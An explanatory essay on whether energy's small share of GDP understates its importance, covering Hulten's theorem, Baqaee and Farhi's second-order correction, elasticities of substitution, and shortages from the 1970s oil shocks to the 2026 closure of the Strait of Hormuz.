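# Energy's small share of GDP and the argument about essential inputs

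## What energy's share of GDP measures, and Hulten's theorem

Energy's share of GDP is the money an economy spends on fuel and electricity in a year, divided by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services it produces that year. In the United States, the share has mostly stayed between 5 and 8 percent since the mid-1980s. Economists often use such shares to judge how much a sector matters, and Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978, gives them good reason to do so. Critics answer that almost nothing can be made without energy, so losing a large part of it would reduce output by far more than its share suggests. The same disagreement now appears in the debate over AI and explosive growth, meaning growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more, about ten times today's rate. The worry there is that essential inputs or tasks that improve slowly, called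 bottlenecks or weak links, will hold back total output, however little anyone spends on them now.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) illustrates the limits of Hulten's theorem by comparing Walmart with the whole US electricity industry. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem implies that the same small loss of efficiency in either would do the economy equal harm. But losing all electricity would do more harm than losing Walmart, because Walmart's customers could go to other supermarkets, and those supermarkets would also close without electricity. Baqaee repeated the comparison in the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), using roughly 3 percent for each, and added that a loss of electricity should hurt much more than an equal gain would help.

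### What the percentage counts

A sector's Domar weight is its total sales divided by GDP, the ratio in the Walmart example. GDP counts only final goods, so the flour that a mill sells to a bakery enters GDP once, as part of the price of the bread. Domar weights count the flour twice, first in the mill's sales and again in the bakery's. Because sectors sell to each other, the weights of all sectors sum to more than one.

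The US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) puts American energy spending in 2024 at $1.51 trillion. That was 5.2 percent of GDP but only 3.0 percent of gross output, which is GDP plus all the intermediate goods that went into making it. Gross output was therefore about 1.7 times GDP, so the Domar weights sum to about 1.7 rather than 1. A sector with a weight of 5 percent accounts for only about 3 percent of gross output.

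The EIA's *U.S. energy spending increased by more than 20% in 2022* (2024) calculates the $1.51 trillion by multiplying the energy that homes, shops, factories and vehicles consume by the average price these end users pay. It leaves out the gas and coal that power stations burn because the price of electricity already includes their cost. Electricity made up 28 percent of the 2022 total, or about 1.9 percent of GDP. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) gives crude oil's share for the world as a whole.

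| What the figure covers | Year | Percent of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy, US end users | 2024 | 5.2 | EIA |
| All energy, US end users (lowest in the series) | 2020 | 4.7 | EIA |
| All energy, US end users (highest in the series) | 1981 | 13.3 | EIA |
| Electricity, US end users | 2022 | about 1.9 | EIA |
| Crude oil, world sales | 1972 | 2 | Baqaee |
| Crude oil, world sales | 1980 | almost 8 | Baqaee |

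The 1.9 percent for electricity is lower than the 3 or 4 percent in the Walmart comparison. Part of the gap probably comes from sales within the industry, such as those from a generating company to a local utility, which a Domar weight can include but a total of end users' bills leaves out. The gap doesn't affect the comparison, which is meant only to show that two sectors of similar size can matter very differently. But anyone who quotes "energy's share" should say which measure they mean, because the figures for an ordinary year range from about 2 percent to about 8 percent.

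Energy's share of GDP also changes a good deal, mostly with prices. Between 2020 and 2022, American energy consumption rose by 7 percent while spending on it rose by 71 percent, raising energy's share from 4.7 to 6.6 percent of GDP. This doesn't mean the country became 40 percent more dependent on energy in two years. Agnolucci, De Lipsis and colleagues, in *The evolution and implications of national energy cost shares*, call the energy cost share a key indicator of energy's importance in an economy, but whether it is a good one depends on what prices measure.

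### The price of the last gallon

People buy gasoline until one more gallon is worth no more to them than it costs. The price therefore matches the value of the least useful gallon anyone buys. An ambulance service pays the same price per gallon as a family on a Sunday outing, although it would pay far more if it had to. Total spending on gasoline is that price times the number of gallons sold, so it can be a small fraction of what the whole supply is worth.

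The economist James Hamilton accepted all this but still defended dollar shares in Econbrowser's *Energy theory of value* (2005). He granted that an economy with no energy would produce nothing, but said the same was true of an economy with no labor or no water. He asked instead how well people would manage with a little less. A driver who gives up Q gallons of gasoline at a price of P could have kept them by giving up P × Q dollars' worth of movies or clothes. Since the driver chose to give up the gasoline, the lost gallons were worth less than P × Q. The total dollar value of the missing fuel across the country, relative to GDP, therefore gives the scale of the damage.

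A reader who signed himself Hal thought this estimate was too low. If gasoline goes from $2 to $3 a gallon and he cuts his use from 1,000 gallons to 900, Hamilton's formula puts the cost at no more than $300, yet his fuel bill rises by $700. The formula measures the loss to the whole economy, not the change in Hal's bill. Hal pays an extra $900 for the 900 gallons he still burns, but the sellers receive that money, so it is a transfer within any economy that includes them. (A country that imports its oil does lose it.) The economy loses the value of the 100 gallons Hal no longer uses, each worth between $2 and $3 to him, or $200 to $300 in total.

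Hamilton acknowledged the limits of his argument. As supply shrinks, each further cut falls on more valuable uses, so the price rises and energy's share of GDP rises with it. He wrote that the same reasoning that gave energy minor importance in 2005 could give it major importance by 2015. The scarcity did not occur. According to EIA figures, US crude oil production rose by almost 80 percent over those ten years, and energy's share of GDP fell from 8.0 to 6.2 percent.

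The most useful reply to Hamilton's post came from Stuart Staniford, whose writing for the website The Oil Drum had prompted it. Staniford pointed out that energy might have a low price because people can do without much of it or use something else, or because they need it for everything but have a huge supply. He thought the second explanation was right. The spending share can be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the share alone which one holds, but the effects of a large loss of energy would differ enormously between them. *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth* (Stern 2010) presents a model along similar lines, in which scarce energy strongly constrains growth and abundant energy matters much less.

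### The theorem

Hamilton's argument about a driver generalizes to a whole economy, with all its supply chains. Charles Hulten published the general version in 1978 in a paper on growth accounting, which traces a country's growth to its sources. His result concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. A bakery's TFP rises when the same flour, ovens and hours of work yield more bread.

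Hulten's theorem is that in an efficient economy a small productivity change in one sector changes aggregate output by that change times the sector's Domar weight. In symbols:

d log Y = λ × d log A

Here Y is aggregate output, A is the productivity of the sector, λ (lambda) is its Domar weight, and "d log" means a small proportional change. If productivity changes in several sectors at once, the effects on output add up.

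If productivity falls by 1 percent in a sector with a weight of 5 percent, aggregate output falls by 0.05 × 1 percent, or 0.05 percent. Suppose GDP is $100 billion and the sector sells $5 billion of its product, $2 billion to households and $3 billion to other firms. After the fall in productivity, the same workers and machines produce $50 million less. If buyers share the shortfall in proportion to their purchases, households lose $20 million of goods, which they valued at about what they paid, and firms lose $30 million of an input. Each firm had been buying that input up to the point where another dollar's worth added just a dollar to the value of its own output, so together the firms produce $30 million less. The two losses total $50 million, or 0.05 percent of GDP. The weight includes all of a sector's sales because a weight based only on sales to households would miss the $30 million.

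The calculation so far ignores how people would adapt. Managers could move workers into the damaged sector, or send its product to the firms that need it most. In an efficient economy, though, the last hour of work is worth the same everywhere, and the last unit of each good is worth the same to every user. Moving a little of either therefore gains almost nothing. Small rearrangements near an optimum have no first-order effect, a result known as the envelope theorem. Prices at such an optimum already measure what a little more or less of each good is worth to the whole economy.

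Baqaee and Farhi list the details that economists can ignore when they use sales figures to estimate a small shock's effect on GDP: the shape of the production network, how easily one input can replace another, returns to scale, and how freely workers and capital can move between sectors.

The theorem has conditions, and energy markets do not fully meet several of them. All producers must take prices as given, and there must be no wedge between what a good costs to make and what its users pay for it. Baqaee explains that market power, taxes and financial frictions create such wedges. Sales then no longer measure a good's value at the margin, and shifting resources between users changes total output even when the shock is small. Oil has a cartel, motor fuel is taxed, and regulators set many electricity tariffs, so the theorem is only a rough guide for energy. The theorem also applies directly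 to aggregate TFP, and it extends to GDP only if people keep working as much as before or if GDP is redefined to include the value of leisure.

For this dispute, the most important condition of Hulten's theorem is that the shock be small. The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a shock as proportional to its size. A second-order approximation also counts how the sector's share changes during the shock. With US figures for 2024, the formula implies that losing 1 percent of the energy on its way to end users would reduce GDP by about $15 billion, or 0.05 percent, which is a sensible estimate. The same arithmetic implies that losing all energy would reduce GDP by 5.2 percent, about as much as a bad recession. Both Hamilton and Staniford would reject that figure.

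### The elephant and the rabbit

How far the rule holds between those two cases depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy. The standard measure is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose energy doubles in price relative to everything else. If σ is 1, firms halve the energy they use per unit of other inputs, and energy's share of spending stays the same. If σ is 0.5, they cut that ratio by only about 29 percent, and their spending on energy rises by about 41 percent relative to spending on other inputs. Economists call inputs with σ below 1 complements, and when one of them becomes scarcer relative to the other, its share of spending grows.

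Economic models often use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, a formula for output in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. The case σ = 1, called Cobb–Douglas, is the only one in which spending shares never change. Baqaee and Farhi note that the first-order rule is then exact for shocks of any size, provided one measures both the shock and the loss in logarithms. In any CES function with σ at or below 1, energy is also an essential input, meaning that output is zero without it, whatever its share of spending. An input can therefore be essential and still be fairly easy to economize on over the range that matters in practice.

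*The Fable of the Elephant and the Rabbit?* (Hogan and Manne, 1977) compares the economy to a stew made from one elephant and one rabbit, where the rabbit is the energy sector and the elephant is the rest of the economy. Whether the stew tastes mostly of elephant depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. If σ is high enough, the economy can use much less energy and produce almost as much as before, so energy's small share of GDP is a fair guide to its importance. If σ is close to zero, output falls nearly in step with energy use, and the share is a poor guide.

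This shifted the argument from whether energy is important to the value of a number economists can try to estimate. For an input with a share as small as energy's, σ nearly equals the percentage by which users cut their consumption when the price rises by one percent and output stays the same. Staniford asked for much the same thing in 2005 when he wondered why economists looked at energy's price instead of at how little its use responds to price. But an estimate from small price changes may mislead about big ones, because σ need not stay constant as energy becomes scarce. In *Macroeconomic Consistency issues in E3 Modeling*, Ghersi and Hourcade (2006) returned to the fable with models that link energy, the economy and the environment. They found that conventional CES functions may significantly bias estimates of cost when an economy moves far from its starting point.

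## Why shares mislead when substitution is low

Hulten's theorem weights a shock to a sector by the sector's share of GDP before the shock, but a large shock can change that share a great deal. Baqaee and Farhi base their critique on this point, and their second-order term is the change in the sector's share as its productivity changes.

### How the share moves during a shock

In their simplest case, every sector sells one good straight to households and firms buy nothing from each other. The second-order term is then

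λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/ρ)

Here λ is the sector's Domar weight before the shock, and ρ (rho) is an elasticity of substitution between its good and the others. Unlike an ordinary σ, ρ describes the whole economy after workers have moved between sectors as far as they can. If the sector's productivity rises by 1 percent, its sales rise by (1 − 1/ρ) percent relative to the sales of any other sector. Multiplying by λ(1 − λ) converts this into the change in its share of GDP. The full approximation is

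change in log Y ≈ λ × log A + ½ × λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/ρ) × (log A)²

where log A is the size of the shock, with zero meaning no shock and −0.69 meaning that productivity halves. Without the second piece, this is Hulten's formula. The ½ is there because the share changes gradually, so the right weight for the whole shock is roughly the average of the shares before and after.

Under Cobb–Douglas, where spending shares never change, ρ is 1 and the second piece is zero. If ρ is 0.5, (1 − 1/ρ) is −1, and the sector's relative sales rise by about 1 percent for every 1 percent of productivity it loses. The second piece is then negative whether the shock is good or bad, because (log A)² is always positive. Complements therefore magnify losses, since each further cut falls on a more valuable use, as Hamilton argued, and they shrink gains, since each extra unit adds less. When ρ is above 1, the opposite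 happens. In EconomicDynamics Research Agenda, Baqaee expects a bad shock to Walmart to shrink its share of sales, while a bad shock to oil or electricity would make their shares "skyrocket".

A small share does little to reduce this error as a proportion of Hulten's estimate. The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term is ½(1 − λ)(1 − 1/ρ) log A, which hardly depends on λ when λ is small. If ρ is 0.5 and productivity halves, the second-order term adds about a third to the loss that Hulten's formula predicts, whether the sector's share is 1 percent or 5 percent.

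The ability to move workers matters as much as consumers' willingness to switch goods. If no one can change sectors, ρ equals the consumers' own elasticity of substitution, and the second-order term grows without limit as that elasticity approaches zero. If everyone can move freely, (1 − 1/ρ) never falls below −1, even when consumers insist on fixed proportions, because the economy can send more workers to the damaged sector. Low substitution therefore does the most harm when the damaged sector also can't expand. (With supply chains the formula has an extra term, for changes in the sum of all the Domar weights.)

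### Oil and gas against retail trade

To see how much this matters, Baqaee and Farhi fitted a model to data on 88 American industries, excluding government. They set the elasticity between labor and purchased inputs at 0.5 and the elasticity among purchased inputs at 0.001, so a firm could barely replace one purchased input with another. Households could switch between goods more easily, with an elasticity of 0.9, and workers could not change industries. They then compared shocks of different sizes to oil and gas extraction with shocks to retail trade (excluding cars), which has a similar sales share.

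For retail trade, the model's output stayed close to what Hulten's formula predicts. For oil and gas, large bad shocks cut output much more than the formula predicts, and good shocks raised it less than it predicts. A large bad shock to oil and gas reduced output more than one to any other industry, including larger ones such as construction. Small bad shocks to construction reduced output more than small bad shocks to oil and gas, but the ranking reversed when the shocks were very large. An industry's rank can therefore depend on the size of the shock, which a single weight cannot show.

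Baqaee and Farhi give two reasons for the difference. The first is that almost every firm uses oil and gas, directly or indirectly. If only some goods needed energy, households could switch to the others, but when every good needs it equally, all prices rise together and switching doesn't help. Only the firms' own ability to use less energy then matters. The second is that the oil and gas industry buys relatively little from other industries, so the economy has few inputs it could send there to raise production.

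A simpler model shows how much the second reason matters. In it, every firm uses energy in the same proportion, and θ (theta) is the elasticity of substitution between energy and labor. If workers can produce more energy, the second-order term is λ(1 − λ)(θ − 1). If the supply of energy is fixed, the term is λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/θ), which is 1/θ times as large. A fixed supply therefore doubles the term when θ is 0.5 and makes it five times as large when θ is 0.2.

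The simulation depends on elasticities for which only rough estimates were available. One check was whether sales shares in the model's industries moved about as much as real ones do. Over four-year periods, the measure of this movement was 0.27 in the data and 0.267 in the model. It was only 0.176 in a version of the model where workers could change industries freely, and almost zero under Cobb–Douglas. This supports low substitution and limited mobility. But the check assumes that changes in productivity cause all the movement in shares, when some of it surely comes from changes in what people want to buy.

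### A worked example

A CES production function gives exact answers for shocks of any size. Suppose energy's share of spending is s = 0.05 and σ is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1 / (s/E + (1 − s)/X)

where E is the quantity of energy, X is the quantity of everything else, and all three are multiples of today's level. With E = X = 1, output is 1.

If the economy loses half its energy, s/E rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and output falls to 1/1.05, a loss of 4.8 percent. Under Cobb–Douglas the loss would be 3.4 percent, so the rule based on shares is still fairly accurate. If the economy loses 90 percent of its energy, s/E rises to 0.50 and output falls to 1/1.45, a loss of 31 percent, compared with 11 percent under Cobb–Douglas. Energy's share of spending is then 0.50/1.45, or about 34 percent, up from 5 percent. Unlimited energy would make s/E zero and raise output to 1/0.95, a gain of only 5.3 percent.

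The second-order formula is fairly accurate for the smaller cut but understates the loss from the larger one. With λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, it puts the loss from halving energy at 4.5 percent, close to the true 4.8 percent. For the 90 percent cut, it gives 21 percent instead of 31 percent. It also implies that a tenfold increase in energy would slightly reduce output, which is absurd. The formula shows the direction of the error in Hulten's rule, but estimating the loss from a disastrous cut requires the whole production function.

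The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, starting from an energy share of 5 percent. In the last row, energy stays at today's level while everything else becomes unlimited.

| Change | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy falls by half | −13% | −4.8% | −3.7% | −3.4% |
| Energy falls by 90 percent | −79% | −31% | −14% | −11% |
| Energy becomes unlimited | +1.3% | +5.3% | +23% | no limit |
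| Everything else becomes unlimited | 2.1 times | 20 times | 160,000 times | no limit |

### The ceiling on output

The last row follows from the general CES formula:

Y = [s × E^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1 − s) × X^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the term containing X shrinks toward zero as X grows. Setting E = 1 leaves only s inside the brackets, and output can never exceed

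s^(−σ/(1−σ))

times today's level. With s = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.05, or 20 times today's output. The economy approaches it gradually. A tenfold rise in everything except energy gives 6.9 times today's output, and a hundredfold rise gives 16.8 times. Energy's share of spending rises all the while, and it reaches 34 percent when the other inputs have grown tenfold, just as it did when energy fell by 90 percent. Under CES, the share depends only on the ratio of the two inputs, so energy can become scarce without any fall in its supply.

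With σ = 0.5, doubling energy's share from 5 to 10 percent would halve the ceiling on output, from 20 times today's level to 10. Raising σ to 0.8 while keeping the share at 5 percent would multiply the ceiling by 8,000. The share is nearly all one needs to know to estimate the effect of a small shock, but σ matters far more for how far output could grow on a fixed supply of energy.

An input can therefore be essential without being a bottleneck. Energy is essential in every column of the table, even under Cobb–Douglas. But with σ at 0.8, a fixed energy supply wouldn't noticeably hold back output until the economy was enormously larger, while with σ at 0.2 it would do so almost at once. Even with a low σ, energy becomes a bottleneck only if its supply, or the efficiency with which people use it, grows more slowly than everything else. Showing that electricity is a bottleneck requires evidence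 that σ is low and that supply can't keep up, not just that an economy can't run without it.

### Is the share wrong even for small changes?

Baqaee and Farhi accept that shares are the right weights for small shocks in an efficient economy, but some physicists and ecological economists disagree. Ayres and Warr argued in *Accounting for Growth* that the use of exergy, the part of energy that can do useful work, has been an important driver of economic growth. Kümmel and Lindenberger (2020), in *Energy, Entropy, Constraints, and Creativity in Economic Growth and Crises*, reject what they call the cost-share theorem, the standard result that an input's output elasticity equals its share of total costs. Output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1 percent. They put the cost shares in the G7 countries at roughly 70 percent for labor, 25 percent for capital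 and 5 percent for energy, but think energy's true elasticity is much higher than 5 percent.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the standard result from cost minimization, using the same reasoning about firms' purchases as Hulten's theorem. Suppose a firm has costs and sales of $100 each and spends $5 on energy. One percent more energy costs 5 cents, so it should add about 5 cents of output, or 0.05 percent. If energy's output elasticity were 0.4, those 5 cents would add 40 cents of output, and the firm would keep buying more energy until the gain no longer exceeded the cost. Even if firms don't minimize costs perfectly, their spending reflects what they believe each input is worth.

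Kümmel and Lindenberger reply that firms often cannot take the opportunity. A machine can't use more power than it was designed for, and the technology of the day limits how many workers a firm can replace with machines and energy. When they add these limits to the firm's problem, each input's weight depends on its market price plus a "shadow price", the money value of the limits. Energy's weight can then exceed its cost share. *The underestimated contribution of energy to economic growth* (Ayres, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2013) also argues from physical limits on substitution. For evidence, *How energy conversion drives economic growth* (Kümmel and Lindenberger, 2014) fits production functions to data for Germany, Japan and the United States in the second half of the twentieth century. It finds that energy's output elasticity is far above its cost share and that labor's is far below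 labor's cost share.

Kümmel and Lindenberger's point about machines is sound over short periods. A factory running at full capacity may have to idle 1 percent of its machines if it loses 1 percent of its electricity, while 1 percent more electricity would be useless. Similarly, in Baqaee and Farhi's theory, Hulten's formula becomes uninformative even about tiny shocks as ρ approaches zero. But this makes small cuts in energy damaging without making small increases valuable, and Kümmel and Lindenberger need both if energy is to explain decades of growth. Over decades, firms can also buy different machines. If energy were worth several times its price, they would have a strong reason to buy machines that used more of it.

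The statistical evidence is also inconclusive. Kümmel and Lindenberger point out that American industrial output fell by more than 5 percent between 1973 and 1975 while industry's energy use fell by more than 7 percent. With a weight of 5 percent, the lost energy explains a fall in output of only 0.35 percent. But the econometrician Edward Denison, whom they criticize for using that weight, had applied it to a cut in energy with no change in capital or labor. In a recession, firms also lay off workers and leave machines idle, and they buy less energy because they are producing less. Kümmel and Lindenberger themselves say that energy and growth affect each other, which makes it hard to estimate an elasticity from how the two move together. The mainstream view is therefore more convincing about small changes, at least once firms have had time to adjust, and the case for energy's importance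 is stronger when it rests on large changes and a low σ.

### How easily other inputs replace energy

Estimates of σ for energy vary mainly with the time users have to adjust. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, use a short-run value of 0.02, which they had estimated from American data on fossil fuels. At a value this low, firms use energy and other inputs in almost fixed proportions. They use a low value mainly because fossil fuel's share of income closely follows its price. If users could easily cut back when the price rose, spending would rise much less than the price.

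With an elasticity of substitution of 0.02, halving energy in the worked example would reduce output by 47 percent, and output could never rise more than 6 percent above today's level without more energy. The second result is clearly wrong for the long run, since output per worker in the United States kept growing after fossil-fuel use per worker peaked in the early 1970s.

Hassler and colleagues explain this growth by a change in the direction of research. By their measure, energy-saving technology hardly improved between 1949 and 1973. It improved quickly once oil prices rose in the 1970s, as if inventors had turned from saving labor and capital to saving fuel. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) conclude that energy is hard to replace in the short run but that other inputs can substitute for it significantly in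 the long run. Their model also keeps energy's share of income fairly stable over long periods, much as Cobb–Douglas would. Casey (2017) likewise found that the standard approach to modeling energy conflicts with short-run American data. To match both the short-run and long-run elasticities, he built a "putty-clay" model, in which firms can choose how much energy a new machine will need but can't change it afterwards.

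In *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, Stern and Kander (2011) estimated σ between 0.64 and 0.69 from about a century and a half of Swedish data, though they thought these figures might be somewhat too high. σ is hard to estimate because easier substitution and better energy-saving technology both reduce the energy an economy needs, and the data don't neatly separate the two effects. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) shows that raising the assumed σ from 0.444 to 0.95 makes measured progress in saving energy ten times as large.

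In Stern and Kander's model, as in the worked example, output eventually stops growing if neither the supply of energy nor the technology for using it improves, however productive labor becomes. They simulated Sweden's economy with energy use fixed at its 1800 level and found that income per person in 2000 would have been 42 percent of its actual level. When they also held the quality of fuels and energy-saving technology fixed, income per person fell to a third of its 1800 level, partly because a much larger population had to share the same amount of energy. They don't present these as realistic histories, since saving, population and invention would all have responded.

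Sweden's history also shows that energy can constrain growth tightly in one century and loosely in another, even with the same σ. In 1800, energy, including firewood, food for workers and fodder for animals, made up about half the value of Sweden's gross output. With a share of one half and σ between 0.64 and 0.69, the ceiling formula allows output to grow by a factor of only about three to five without more energy or better ways of using it. With a share of 5 percent and the same range of σ, the factor is roughly 200 to 800.

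## What happened when energy supplies were cut

Hulten's formula and the CES calculations give nearly the same results for small cuts in energy but diverge as the cuts get larger, so real shortages offer some evidence about which to trust. The oil shocks of the 1970s, Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 were all much larger than the 1 percent changes for which the formula works best.

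### The oil shocks of the 1970s

Between 1972 and 1974 the price of crude oil rose from $3.50 to $11 a barrel as OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, restricted supply. Further restrictions, along with the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran, pushed the price to a peak of $37 in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi used these years to measure the error in Hulten's formula. Because they were studying past events, they knew how oil's share of world GDP had changed and could put that change into their second-order formula instead of guessing σ.

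World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. The size of the supply shock is harder to pin down, because the main problem was that production stopped growing at its usual pace. Baqaee and Farhi compared each year's growth with the average and added up the differences from 1973 to 1980, which left production 13 percent below trend. Hulten's formula multiplies this by the share before the shock, while the second-order formula uses the average of the shares before and after, which is 4.7 percent:

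Hulten's formula: 1.8% × 13% = 0.23% of world output

Second-order formula: 4.7% × 13% = 0.61% of world output

The corrected loss is 2.6 times larger, and that ratio would be the same for a shortfall of 5 percent or 20 percent. This supports the critics' view that the uncorrected estimate was too low. Still, 0.61 percent of output is a small loss for the 1970s energy crisis, the most famous of the century.

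The loss of output can be small even when oil is hard to replace. For a 13 percent shortfall to raise oil's share from 1.8 to 7.6 percent in a CES production function, the elasticity of substitution (σ) has to be about 0.08, which is close to fixed proportions. The true σ was probably higher, since fear of future shortages also drove up the price, especially in 1979. Even with σ at 0.08, the function puts the loss at about 0.5 percent of output, because oil started from such a small share.

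World output in fact fell much more than 0.61 percent below its trend. Krugman calculates in *The Harm from Hormuz* that in 1975 the world burned about 17.5 percent less oil than the pre-1973 trend implied, and that output was roughly 7.5 percent below trend. If the missing oil caused the whole shortfall in output, each 1 percent of lost oil reduced output by more than 0.4 percent, when oil's share of GDP was only about 4 percent. But a recession also reduces demand for oil, so some of the drop in oil use was a result of lower output. The early 1970s were also the end of an unusually long boom, and a trend based on the boom years may exaggerate what the world would have produced without the embargo.

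Baqaee and Farhi's estimate also leaves out the layoffs and cancelled investment that higher oil prices can cause, because it holds employment and capital fixed, so they expect the full loss to be larger. The 1970s show that oil's share can quadruple during a shortage, but don't provide a reliable figure for the total harm.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany in 2022 is a better test, because economists published a forecast before the gas stopped. Russia had been supplying about 55 percent of Germany's gas imports when it invaded Ukraine that February. In March, Bachmann, Baqaee, Moll and six co-authors estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi's multi-sector model gave losses below 1 percent, so the nine economists added simpler calculations with a very low elasticity of substitution (σ) to allow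 for worse outcomes. They called the costs substantial but manageable.

Many people in government and industry thought this was reckless. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, warned of mass unemployment and poverty, and Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, said an embargo could bring the worst crisis since the Second World War. They argued that without gas there would be no basic chemicals, and without those no plastics, medicines or cars.

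The two sides disagreed about the value of σ, but only within a very small range. Suppose gas accounts for 1 percent of spending and its supply falls by 30 percent. If σ is zero, meaning inputs are used in fixed proportions, output also falls by 30 percent. If σ is 0.05, output falls by 11 percent, and if σ is 0.1, it falls by only 2.3 percent. A little flexibility is therefore enough to reduce a collapse to an ordinary recession. The most pessimistic forecasters predicted a loss of 12 percent of GDP, according to Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs doubles down on oil and economy message for 2026*.

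Germany never imposed an embargo on Russian gas, but Russia reduced deliveries from June and stopped them around the end of August. Germany then had only a mild recession. In a 2023 retrospective for the Brookings Institution, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann found that Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries and cut its total gas use by about 20 percent (26 percent in industry and 17 percent among households). Production fell sharply in the most energy-intensive industries, but not in industry as a whole. The supply chains that Brudermüller worried about continued to work because firms imported products that needed gas to make. Chemical firms, for example, could buy ammonia from abroad instead of making it from gas.

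Critics say that Germany was lucky with the weather. The mild winter explains part of the saving by households, but much less of the saving by industry, which uses most of its gas for purposes other than heating buildings. Germany's gas stores were also still more than half full at the end of the winter, so it had some margin for colder weather. But part of that margin came from Russian gas delivered before the end of August, so an embargo in March or April, which the forecast described, would have been harder to cope with.

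The objection about imports matters more for the theory, because buying Norwegian gas instead of Russian gas makes the shortage smaller without showing how well firms can manage with less gas. Only the 20 percent cut in use tests that. For a cut of this size, the same calculation gives a loss of 20 percent with fixed proportions, 2.7 percent with σ at 0.05 and 0.7 percent with σ at 0.1. A mild recession rules out fixed proportions but doesn't show which of the two higher values of σ is right. Germany also outbid poorer countries for shipments of liquefied gas, so some of the losses fell on people there and don't appear in German GDP.

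Subsidies supported household incomes and helped firms survive, at great expense to the state. But they could not add to the gas supply, and the main scheme preserved the incentive to save gas. The government subsidized only a fixed portion of each customer's past consumption, usually 70 or 80 percent, so anyone who used one unit less still saved its full market price. The economists Tom Krebs and Isabella Weber raise a broader objection. They find that output fell short of its pre-crisis path by about as much as it did in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Gas may not account for all of these losses, since Germany's exporters had other troubles. The predictions of collapse were wrong, but the loss may have been near the top of the economists' 0.5 to 3 percent range, or somewhat above it.

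### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, collapsed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means*, a March analysis by Kilian, Plante and Richter for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, put the potential loss at close to 20 percent of the world's oil supply. The shortfalls of 1973 and 1990 were a little more than 6 percent, and those of 1979 and 1980 were about 4 percent.

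Their model predicted an oil price of $98 a barrel in the second quarter and a fall of 2.9 percentage points in global growth. That figure is an annual rate. It means that output in the quarter would be about 0.7 percent lower than otherwise, compared with the 0.4 percent that Hulten's formula gives if oil's share is 2 percent. The damage over the whole year depended on how long the closure lasted:

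| Length of closure | Highest quarterly oil price | Effect on world growth over 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $98 | −0.2 points |
| Two quarters | $115 | −0.3 points |
| Three quarters | $132 | −1.3 points |

Kilian and colleagues also found that a 10 percent shortfall would reduce second-quarter growth by 1.6 percentage points, slightly more than half the effect of a 20 percent shortfall. Over this range, damage in their model therefore grows slightly more slowly than the shortfall, whereas Baqaee and Farhi's theory predicts that it grows faster.

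In a May 29 note, Goldman Sachs economist Megan Peters modeled a wider shortage, an indefinite loss of all the commodities that the Middle East supplies, including fertilizer, helium, sulfur and aluminum as well as oil. According to the Miami Herald, she first assumed that inputs are used in fixed proportions, so that output of every product falls in step with its scarcest input, and world GDP drops by 27 percent. Ignoring inputs worth less than 0.01 percent of gross output reduces the loss to 10 percent. If each country can also direct scarce supplies to their most valuable uses, the loss falls to 0.4 percent, and if supplies can also be reallocated between countries, it falls below 0.1 percent.

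When helium became scarce, sellers began reallocating it from party balloons, which use 5 to 7 percent of the world's supply, to semiconductor manufacturers. Under fixed proportions, every user, from balloon shops to chip factories, would instead cut back equally. Goldman treated the 27 percent as a mathematical ceiling. It estimated that shortages of commodities other than oil would reduce world GDP by 0.4 to 0.5 percent, and that higher oil and gas prices would take off roughly another 0.5 percentage points.

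In the spring, Krugman argued that most forecasters were too calm and should start from the amount of oil lost instead of a guess about its price. If the world has 20 percent less oil, he reasoned, people must use 20 percent less. Few can switch fuels within months or give up driving and trucking, so much of the reduction would have to come from a slump, and the price would rise until it caused one. His price scenarios ranged from $99 to $372 a barrel. He considered a global recession more likely than not if the strait stayed closed for about three more months, although he acknowledged that the world uses far less oil per dollar of output than it did in 1973.

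The recession had not come by autumn. In October, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, down from 3.5 percent in 2025. In April it had forecast 3.1 percent if the war was short, 2.5 percent in an adverse scenario and around 2 percent in a severe one (Gulf News, *Global growth cut to 3.1%*). The war lasted longer than the mildest scenario assumed, yet growth stayed close to that scenario's forecast, partly because of investment in AI. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that this investment was heavy enough to offset the energy shock, so the growth figure alone understates the damage the shock did.

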